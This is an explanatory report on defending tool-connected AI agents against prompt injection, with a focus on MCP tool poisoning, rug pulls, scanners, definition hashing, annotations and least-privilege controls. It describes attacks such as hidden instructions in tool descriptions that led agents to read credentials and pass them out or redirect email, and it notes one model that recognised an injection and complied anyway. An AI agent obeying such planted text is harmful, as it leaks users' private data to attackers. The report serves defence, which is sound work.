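# Defending tool-connected AI agents against prompt injection: the controls, what they cost, and which ones practitioners report

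## How an agent uses tools and how hostile text reaches it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software that lets it act on a user's behalf, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text the model will read to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The software developer Simon Willison, author of *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, observes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that prompt injection is older than agents but that agents make its consequences more serious. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would, an agent that follows injected text may change a record or send a private file to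 a stranger.

### The agent loop

For example, an AI office assistant might have four tools. Three come from the user's employer: one reads mail, one searches files and one sends mail. The fourth reports the weather and comes from an unknown third party, who also runs its server. The user asks the assistant to read a client's message, find the project schedule the client wants, and reply with the schedule and the forecast for Thursday's site visit.

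Behind such a request runs a loop between the model and an ordinary application. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, sets the loop out in five steps, which in the office assistant look like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request together with the definitions of all four tools. A tool definition consists of a name, a description of what the tool does and a schema for its parameters.
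2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run the mail-reading tool with certain arguments, such as the client's name.
3. The application runs the tool with those arguments and collects the output, known as the tool result.
4. The application sends the model a new request that contains the earlier messages, the model's call and the tool result.
5. The model either proposes another call, in which case the application repeats the cycle, or finishes with an answer.

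The model never runs tools itself, so the application can refuse or alter any call before executing it. The application has less opportunity to do this when the model's provider runs the tool. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the application normally sees the calls only after they have finished.

A model's context is everything it receives as input for its next output, including tool definitions. Anthropic's interface combines the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer wrote into a special system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation). The weather tool's description, which a stranger wrote, is therefore among the assistant's standing instructions before anyone asks about the weather. The model receives the tool's definition and results but never its code, so it cannot directly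 check that the tool does what its description claims. Because step 4 resends the earlier messages, a sentence from one email can influence every later decision in the same task.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Developers increasingly supply tools to this loop through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. MCP's July 2026 release announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though this figure doesn't show how many people use them.

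Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that the user runs, here the office assistant. It creates a client for each outside service, and each client connects to exactly one server, which offers the tools. The client first requests a list of tools and receives their definitions; later it sends calls and receives results. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* gives the example of a weather tool, where the client sends a location and the server returns a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions.

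The architecture keeps servers apart. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers or read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This separation works for network connections, but it ends when the host combines text from all the servers into one context for one model. *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, showed how a hostile server can exploit this. The client adds a server's tool descriptions to the context on connection, so a hostile description can change how the model uses other servers' tools even if the model never calls the hostile one. The model then connects components that the protocol was meant to isolate. The applications and models that Trail of Bits tried in spring 2025 followed such a description. Newer models may resist more often, but the description still enters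 the context the same way.

### Why instructions and data share one channel

Databases once had a similar weakness, which parameterized queries fully fixed. The developer sends the command and the user's value to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data.

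Chat systems try to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train models to give text from tools less authority than text from users. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether a model's internal activations reflect these labels. They trained simple classifiers on the activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so the classifiers could learn only from the tags. On real conversations, the same classifiers responded mostly to style. They classified text that sounded like the model's own reasoning as reasoning, even when it was tagged as user input. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

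Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a more general limit. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one internal representation and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that the observer can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.98 the observer still errs 1% of the time. The proof then adds that untrusted text enters the same calculation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behavior over the unlimited number of ways to encode one message. So no mechanism inside the model can guarantee perfect prevention.

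How much the theorem matters depends on the overlap. The vectors for single tokens certainly overlap, because a word gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the deeper representations, which take in context, overlap too, and measurements by Ye and colleagues make that plausible. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a well-trained model will fail, and the rate could be low. Its most practical part is its list of exceptions, which includes policy engines outside the model that decide whether a tool call may go ahead, and architectures that process trusted and untrusted text separately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

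### Direct injection, indirect injection and tool poisoning

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text, usually to override the developer's instructions. This overlaps with what Willison calls jailbreaking, which is tricking a model into saying something its maker doesn't want it to say. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a problem that only embarrasses someone else. Direct injection matters little for the office assistant, because its user is the person to protect.

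Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the agent reads while doing its job. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides in their CV an instruction to approve the application. For the office assistant, such text could be in the client's email, a shared file or the weather server's reply. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user's account, and can reach the inbox with just an email address.

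Tool poisoning is indirect injection placed in a tool's definition instead of in its results. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term in April. Hostile instructions can therefore reach the assistant through the weather tool's description at the start and through its replies later.

A model that resists hostile text in a tool's result may not resist it in the tool's description. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the same hostile text in each place, keeping everything else fixed. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the safer model became the less safe one when the text moved. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's task in 8.8% of cases when the text was in a result and 74.6% when it was in a description, while GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9% of cases for results and 6.8%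 for descriptions. Differences this large were rare. Testing only tool results understated a model's worse figure by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was only 1.4, and two models accounted for much of the mean. Still, someone choosing a model for the office assistant could not tell from a test of one route how the model would fare on the other.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, with a plausible business message around the request, and that filters which sort inputs into malicious and ordinary usually miss them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can also corrupt the arguments of a tool call, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. If the client's message contains a wrong reply address, the assistant may send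 the schedule there while doing what the user asked.

### What an attacker needs

Security engineers have long called this kind of failure the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without certain privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends designing on the assumption that the trick will sometimes work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison, since the agent can reach files, credentials and internal services that the attacker cannot. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do.

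Willison calls the three capabilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a secret and follow an attacker's instruction to send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this. External communication is the easiest to overlook, because a tool that loads a web image or offers the user a link can leak data just as an email tool can.

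The office assistant has all three capabilities even without the weather tool. The mailbox holds both private messages and messages from strangers, the file search reaches more private data, and the send tool can send that data out. The weather tool can also bring in hostile text, and it can leak private data because the arguments of every call go to the stranger's server. The MCP specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before a call to guard against such leaks.

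A tool's danger therefore depends on what other tools the agent has. Model Context Protocol's post on tool annotations (2026) makes this point about an email-search tool and concludes that risk belongs to the session, not to any single server. Users of MCP routinely combine servers whose authors don't know of one another. For a similar email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing replies only to approved recipients. Each of these restrictions makes the assistant less useful; a sales office that ignores unknown senders, for example, will lose customers.

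OpenAI uses a related scheme from conventional security engineering called source-and-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. The two schemes largely coincide for data theft, where untrusted content is the source, outside communication is the sink, and private data flows between them. Source-and-sink analysis also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as an instruction to delete the user's files. That attack needs a source and a sink but no outside channel, so an assistant cut off from the network would still be exposed to it.

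### Where a control can act

The client's email, the schedule and the forecast pass through several points at which a defender can intervene.

| Point | What happens in the office assistant | What a control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The host loads the weather tool's description into the context | Check the text before the model reads it |
| Permission | The host decides which tools the task may use, and with what arguments | Withhold a tool or narrow its arguments |
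| Result | The client's message comes back from the mail tool | Screen or label the text; train the model to resist instructions in it |
| Data flow | An address in the message becomes the recipient of the reply | Track where each value came from and restrict what it may influence |
| Execution | A tool's code runs and opens network connections | Confine the code and limit where data can go |
| Approval | The reply waits for a decision before it goes out | Ask a person or a reviewing model to allow or refuse it |

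In practice the points overlap in time, and approval comes just before the call runs. Least privilege means limiting a program to the access its task requires. Provenance is a record of where data came from, and an outbound control limits where an agent or its tools may send data. An approval prompt asks a person for a decision, and an automated reviewer is a model that decides in the person's place. MCP's specification recommends but does not require that a human able to deny tool calls always be present, and people who face many approval prompts may click through them.

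The Frontier Model Forum separates probabilistic controls, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text, from deterministic ones, such as a rule that mail may go only to listed addresses. Probabilistic controls lower the chance that an attack succeeds. A deterministic rule holds however persuasive the hostile text is, provided that the developer wrote the right rule and the model cannot override it. Kashyap and colleagues report that defenses in the prompt or the model require little change to the agent but rely on the model to tell trusted text from untrusted text, while defenses built into the application constrain the agent more firmly but often require developers to rebuild it.

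### How researchers measure a defense

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If the assistant forwards the private file in 10 of 200 test attacks, the rate is 5%. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. This is the concern behind Willison's remark that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

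Researchers report two error rates for controls that sort items into harmless and harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the control wrongly flags or blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Both rates should be interpreted in light of how rare attacks are. If a mail filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% received 10,000 ordinary messages and 10 hostile ones, it would catch nine attacks and miss one, but it would also flag 100 ordinary messages, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The missed attack could still fail because the model may ignore it, so a filter's false negative rate is not the attack success rate of the whole agent.

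Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes with a defense on and no attack present. An attack success rate can mislead without it, because an assistant that refuses every tool call is perfectly secure but cannot complete any task that needs a tool. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder form of this problem. The weaker models of that year were often harder to attack, partly because they could not carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. The paper also reports utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task with no harmful side effect.

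An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is very easy to build a defense that stops any particular known attack, so a low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. Testers can approximate an adaptive attacker by running several attacks on each case and counting the defense as having failed if any of them succeeds.

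Many studies take their figures from AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, and pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. Fixed program checks on the final state, such as whether an email was sent or money moved, determine whether the user's task and the attack succeeded. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn adds longer tasks and third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow, which makes it harder for a defense to score well by ignoring everything that looks like an instruction. AgentDojo's standard attacks are placed in content such as email bodies and files, so a good score doesn't show how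 a model would handle a poisoned tool description.

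## Checking tool descriptions before the model reads them

Invariant Labs, an AI security company, made tool poisoning public on April 1, 2025, by demonstrating it against Cursor, a coding agent. Its researchers wrote a tool that supposedly added two numbers and hid instructions for the agent in the tool's description. When a user asked for a sum, the agent read files containing credentials and passed their contents to the tool's server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version that left out the stolen data. In a second demonstration, a poisoned description from one server changed how the agent used a legitimate email tool from another, so that every message went to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named.

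Three weeks later, Trail of Bits described the same weakness under the name "line jumping". Together, the two posts already recommended most of the controls in this section: connecting only to trusted servers, showing people the full tool description, scanning it, and sending an alert when it changes.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of attacks through tool descriptions. They added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and ran 1,348 test cases on 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. This happened in 36.5% of cases on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Every model refused in under 3% of cases. The most effective descriptions, which succeeded in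 46.7% of cases, left the user's request unchanged but altered one argument of the tool call.

Those models are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 newer models. They connected each model to its tools through eleven frameworks for building agents, and also directly through OpenAI's interface. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. An attack counted as a success if the agent sent out a call that served the attacker or contacted a server the researchers controlled. In about one in eight successes, that server received the planted secret.

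Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to poison because they follow instructions better. This is no longer generally true. Mistral's newer and larger models did worse than its older and smaller ones, but Anthropic's newer models did far better than their predecessors. The scenarios came from published attacks, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect training on similar examples, and a new kind of poisoned description could succeed more often. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted anyway.

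Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none of them inspects a tool description before passing it to the model. An agent may do well without such a check if its model resists injection, but if the model is weak, the agent has no other defense at this point.

### Vetted directories

A company or platform operator can check servers before installation by keeping an approved directory. It examines each server's publisher, code and tool definitions, and users may connect only to servers on the list. For example, the office assistant's employer would decide whether to allow the stranger's weather tool. Reviewers can use evidence the client never receives, such as source code or the publisher's record.

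*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 servers on one public marketplace. It also cites a survey of 1,899 open-source servers in which 5.5% showed tool poisoning. A small list of servers is easier to vet, but it leaves out tools that people want.

A review also goes out of date, because the weather tool's publisher runs the server and can change its code or description the day after approval without anyone installing a new version. Signed definitions, which Shaikh and Montaruli recommend, would let a client confirm who wrote a definition, but a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned one. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol, most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. They would therefore treat the weather tool as trusted even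 if the user installed it only because it came up first in a search.

### Showing the user the full definition

In the Cursor demonstration, the model read text that the user never saw. Invariant Labs therefore proposed that clients display the whole tool description and mark which parts go to the model. The user could then refuse a weather tool whose description mentions email.

This depends on people reading and understanding what they see. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 benign descriptions from ten servers, so someone with four such servers would have about 50 to read. Trail of Bits warns of the "human-as-the-rubber-stamp" and says people tend to consult AI assistants on matters at the edge of their expertise, where they are poorly equipped to notice a subtle change.

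Existing displays make checking harder. Huang and colleagues found that some clients showed descriptions on a settings page during setup but not when the tool ran. The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding extension, contained every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. A display should also reveal normally invisible characters, since a model can still receive them. However, hidden-character attacks failed in all 209 valid trials in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests on the models of July 2026.

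### Scanning by pattern or by model

A scanner reads each tool definition and flags or blocks suspicious ones. The simplest kind searches for fixed patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that flags a description if it contains wording typical of injected instructions, encoded text, or more than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 benign descriptions (7.2%). The wording check made all 20 detections. The other 25 attacks either placed their hostile text outside the description or used wording that the patterns did not cover.

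Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions with a harmless instruction to use a neighboring tool instead. Such instructions are common in both good documentation and poisoned descriptions. If false alarms occurred independently for 7.2% of tools, an assistant with 20 legitimate tools would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is probably lower because these cross-references cluster within certain servers, but a client that blocked every flagged tool would still disable useful ones.

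Other scanners use a trained classifier or a language model to assess meaning. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines both with pattern matching. Patterns catch the obvious cases first. A classifier trained on attack examples scores what remains, and a language model then labels it "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If the label is "unsure", the classifier's score determines the result.

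Xing and colleagues compared their system with two existing scanners, MCP-Scan and MCP-Shield. Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan ten days after its disclosure. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCP-Shield as a command-line scanner for hidden instructions, covert data channels and descriptions that interfere with other tools. The published precision and recall figures imply the following error rates on 432 hostile and 621 benign items.

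| Scanner | Hostile items missed | Benign items flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, patterns only | 61.1% | 0.6% | 2 ms |
| MCP-Guard, classifier only | 6.5% | 2.3% | 55 ms |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 6.4% | 506 ms |
| MCP-Scan | 14.4% | 0.2% | 613 ms |
| MCP-Shield | 6.5% | 74% | 6,212 ms |

Pattern matching takes almost no time but misses most attacks, much as it did in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. Adding the language model cuts the misses from 6.5% to 0.5% but nearly triples the false alarms. A half-second delay matters little if the client scans only once, when it connects, so the false alarms are the bigger drawback. MCP-Shield's false-alarm rate would make it unusable for automatic blocking.

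The comparison favors MCP-Guard because Xing and colleagues trained its classifier on four-fifths of the collection that supplied the test items. Its pattern detectors also do better on familiar attacks. The detector for one known formatting trick scored 100% on examples of that trick, while the whole pattern stage caught only 38.9% of the mixed attacks. None of these figures comes from tests against adaptive attacks. The language model in the last stage also has to read the hostile text, which exposes it to the attacks it is meant to detect.

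*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), by three members of Huang's team, reports that a scanner flagged 367 of 491 poisoned tool samples from MCPTox (74.7%). The scanner looks for risky capabilities, such as writing files, as well as injected text, so it could also flag a legitimate file tool. A flag is therefore a better reason to confine a tool than to reject it.

Scanning can also reduce privacy. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) explains that the scanner ran some checks on the user's machine but also sent tool names and descriptions to the company's models. A firm whose internal tools have revealing descriptions might not accept that. None of these studies measured benign utility with a scanner on, so the false positive rates are the best available guide to how many useful tools an agent would lose.

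### Recording a hash and asking again

A scan at installation won't catch changes the server later makes to the description. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and compared it to software packages that become malicious after people rely on them. The proposed defense is to record a fingerprint of the approved definition and check every later version against it.

The MCP specification's example of a weather tool has a name, a title, a one-line description and a single required parameter, the location. A client could protect it as follows:

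1. On first connection, the client requests the definition and puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces. Otherwise a harmless change of layout would look like a change of content.
2. The client runs this text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit value. The same text always gives the same value, and no one knows a practical way to make a different text produce it.
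3. The user or an administrator reads the definition and approves it. The client stores the hash together with the tool's name and the server's identity.
4. Whenever the client fetches the definition again, it recomputes the hash before the model sees anything. If the values match, the tool loads without a question.
5. Suppose the server has meanwhile added a sentence to the explanation of the location parameter. The values no longer match, so the client withholds the new version, shows the old and new text side by side, and asks for approval again.

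Step 5 works only if the hash covers the parameter's description as well as the tool's main description. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing the description and the schema. Hashing the annotations too would catch a server that relabels a destructive tool as harmless. Each tool needs its own hash. MCP allows the tool list to vary with a user's permissions, so a single hash for the whole list would trigger an alert whenever a user gained access to another tool.

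The client shouldn't wait for the server to announce a change, because a hostile server can choose not to send the notification MCP provides. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the rug pull to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, the maintainers replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". A hash check doesn't rely on the notification, because the client compares the text it received. The check also takes almost no computation. The frameworks in the study requested the tool list at most once per session, yet none compared one list with the next. MCP-Scan has offered this comparison since its launch.

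The main weakness is the first approval. If the description is already poisoned at that point, later hash checks will not flag it because it has not changed. Legitimate updates, even spelling corrections, also trigger the question in step 5, adding to the prompts that people may click through. Shaikh and Montaruli leave testing of change detection to future work, so the number of extra prompts is unknown.

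### Separating tools with the same name

If the weather server also offered a tool called "send_mail", the model or the client might confuse it with the employer's. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, and a client that combines servers should tell duplicates apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. The client should assign that identifier itself, because two servers can report the same server name.

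A stricter client refuses duplicate tool names. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, attacks on Pydantic AI, a framework that does this, succeeded 16.6% of the time, against 23.4% to 26.1% for most of the other frameworks. The refusal blocked the 14 scenarios in which the hostile server copied a legitimate tool's name. This probably overstates the rule's practical value, since an attacker who knew about it could choose another name. The rule also stops a user from combining two legitimate servers that each have a tool called "search", whereas prefixes would let both run. Neither method helps against a description that refers to another server's tool by its correct name, as in Invariant Labs' email demonstration.

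### What the MCP specification requires

The specification of July 28, 2026, phrases most of its advice to clients as "should" rather than "must". Clients should make clear which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, validate results before the model reads them and keep a log. Its rules on tools do not require a client to scan a tool description, store a hash of it or ask again after it changes.

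The only rule that requires a client to reject a tool's definition concerns formatting. Clients that connect over HTTP must drop a tool if its definition incorrectly marks arguments for copying into network headers. A client can therefore follow every mandatory rule on tools and still load a poisoned description into the model's context.

Stricter rules apply to servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. They must also offer the same tools on every connection to a user with the same permissions. These rules improve servers whose operators follow them, but an attacker running a server will ignore them.

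Framework developers have not taken on checking tool descriptions either. LangChain, whose framework was the most downloaded in Shaikh and Montaruli's sample, told them that its library is meant to pass on MCP information unchanged and is the wrong place for validation. That leaves the check to whoever builds the finished application.

### Annotations and why a client cannot rely on them

MCP also lets a server describe a tool's behavior in a form that software can read. A tool's definition may include four yes-or-no annotations, all of which the specification calls hints.

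| Hint | What "true" means | Value if absent | How a client might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or content | True | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

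If the weather tool has no annotations, the worst-case defaults apply, and a careful client treats it as if it might delete data and might return text from anyone. The March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol reports that many servers leave out the annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A server can also falsely mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it cannot trust, and another reviewer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A client can still safely act on an untrusted annotation that calls for more caution, such as one marking a tool as destructive, but it cannot safely skip a confirmation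 because an untrusted server marked a tool as read-only. Annotations are therefore most useful inside a company that runs both the client and the servers.

Several proposals would add labels for trust and sensitivity. The most developed is a joint draft from GitHub and OpenAI, based on gaps they found while running MCP in production. Others would mark tools that handle secrets or return unsafe output. With such labels, a client could detect when a session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, then require approval for outgoing messages once the assistant has read a stranger's email. The April 2026 charter of MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group still listed the joint proposal as a draft, and the group can only recommend changes. The new labels would have the same weakness as the existing ones, because a hostile server could label its own output trustworthy. The March post recommends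 network controls or sandboxing for firm guarantees.

### What clients did in tests

Huang and colleagues tested seven client applications in November 2025. They connected each one to a hostile server and made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. Four poisoned tools tried to read private files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a program. To test whether each client validated tool definitions, the researchers registered tools with obviously malicious descriptions and checked for a rejection or warning.

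Five of the seven clients did not validate tool definitions. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, validated them partially, by checking the basic structure or catching some obvious patterns. No client scanned them systematically.

| Client | Validation of definitions | Attacks stopped | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
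| Claude Code | None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Partial | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | None | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | None | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Whether a client validated tool definitions did not predict how many attacks it stopped. Claude Desktop and Continue do not check definitions but stopped as many attacks as Cline, mostly because their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to carry out the attacks. Gemini CLI and Claude Code each passed three tests, one of them because a text terminal cannot display the deceptive link.

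Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their design cannot establish this, because Cursor ran on a default mix of models, and Gemini CLI and Langflow also used different ones. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through every framework and found the reverse. Nine of their twelve configurations had overall success rates within three percentage points of one another, while the models ranged from almost 0% to almost 50%. The framework still mattered for some models, changing Llama 4 Maverick's rate by 36.5 points. Finished applications may differ from one another more than frameworks do, because they add instructions and dialogs.

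The table shows results from late 2025, and the vendors may have changed their clients since. The journal version of the study, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), cautions that a "safe" result means only that a client resisted these four attacks, and that more sophisticated attacks might still succeed.

### What a description cannot reveal

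Even a perfect check of tool definitions would leave two openings. One is the text a tool returns later, where only a control on tool results can catch hostile instructions. A weather server's description can be accurate, pass every scan, and keep the same hash for a year before the server returns a forecast containing such instructions.

The other is the tool's code. A tool described as providing forecasts may have code that copies every argument to someone else. A scanner with access to the source can compare the code with the description, but this is difficult. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a test in which a scanner called mcp-scanner checked whether each tool's code matched its description. Both of its reports were wrong. One misinterpreted the ordinary use of an access key, and the other flagged a tool for code that wasn't part of it.

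Tools can also be dangerous by accident. A careless developer may let an argument flow into a system command, and the description wouldn't show it. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) gives this as the reason a scanner that judged tools by their descriptions missed many real vulnerabilities. VIPER-MCP itself traces the flow through the code, then confirms each suspected flaw by running the server. It raised no false alarms on the benign servers in its test, but it missed kinds of flaws that its developers had not yet modeled, such as SQL injection.

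Deliberately malicious code is harder to find. *MalTool* (2026) reports that most existing detectors missed nearly every tool that secretly used the victim's computing power or disrupted a service. Several detectors also flagged many benign tools. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged none, which the paper attributes to its conservative approach.

Running a tool and watching it can reveal more than reading its code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* reports a small test on nine vulnerable servers. Run-time observation flagged all nine, while code analysis flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not yet parse properly. Both methods need a copy of the server. A stranger operates the weather server and the office assistant's employer has no copy of it, so the employer can only limit what the tool receives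 and what the assistant may do after reading its output.

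## Restricting which tools an agent may call and with what arguments

The application can enforce least privilege even when the model follows injected instructions, because it can refuse any call the model proposes. But *PRISM* (2026) reports that mainstream agents receive permission once per session to use every tool on every connected server. With those permissions, the office assistant could send mail even while answering a question about the weather.

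A developer can restrict an agent's tool use at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on which tools the agent can see, which tools it may use at the current step, what arguments it may supply, how much data a call returns, and what authority it may pass to another agent. Coarse restrictions are easy to write but block a lot of legitimate work. Finer ones block less, but the developer must know more about the task in advance to write them.

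### Removing a tool

If the employer removes the weather tool, its description can't put malicious instructions in the context and its arguments can't carry data to the stranger's server. But the user no longer gets a forecast, and the assistant can still read a hostile email and send a private file in reply. Removing the send-mail tool instead stops data from leaving by email, but it could still leave through the weather tool, and the assistant can't send the client the requested reply.

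Tool Filter, a defense published with AgentDojo, instead uses a model to choose the tools each user request needs and hides the others before the agent starts work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) tested it with two small models. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 15.8% to 2.0%, and benign utility fell from 72.5% to 66.7%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, attack success fell from 33.3% to 1.6%, but benign utility fell from 87.7% to 39.5%. Benign utility also fell sharply on AgentDyn, where the next step more often depends on what the agent has just found. A model that picks tools before seeing any tool results will probably leave out some that the task turns out to need.

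### Read-only access

A read-only mode keeps the tools that look things up and withholds those that change or send something. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read. The external read fetches web pages, and the address it requests can carry data out. The paper's system allows local reads without further checks because a read triggered by an attacker can cause harm only through a later write or message, which the system checks.

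For the office assistant, mail reading and file search are local reads. The weather tool is an external read because the stranger's server receives its arguments. With only the two local reads, a hostile email could make the assistant open the payroll file but couldn't make it send the file anywhere. The assistant could still find the schedule and draft the reply, but the user would have to send it. This protection ends if the user turns sending back on in the same session, because the hostile text and the payroll data are already in the context.

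OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that was previously read-only, and advises companies to block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. Companies that approve individual actions rather than whole connectors get this protection automatically.

### Credentials limited in scope and time

A tool list controls what the application will run, but the mail or file service also checks the agent's credentials, so restricting those limits the damage even if the application has a bug. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token that records who started the task, which agent is running it and what it is for. The system then exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. These credentials stay out of the model's context.

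The office assistant might receive a file credential that covers only the client's project folder and expires after fifteen minutes. A hostile email then couldn't get the assistant to open the payroll file, and a stolen credential would work for at most fifteen minutes. But during that time the assistant could still send anything in the project folder to anyone, because its mail credential permits sending.

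Short-lived credentials work badly for recurring tasks. If the user wants the client to receive a new forecast every morning, a person or program must renew the permission each time. The Frontier Model Forum says recurring tasks are particularly difficult to handle with permissions that end with each task, a problem because such tasks are a main benefit of agents. Ending a task also doesn't necessarily cancel its credentials. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because a token already issued to another service may remain valid.

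### Permissions granted for each task

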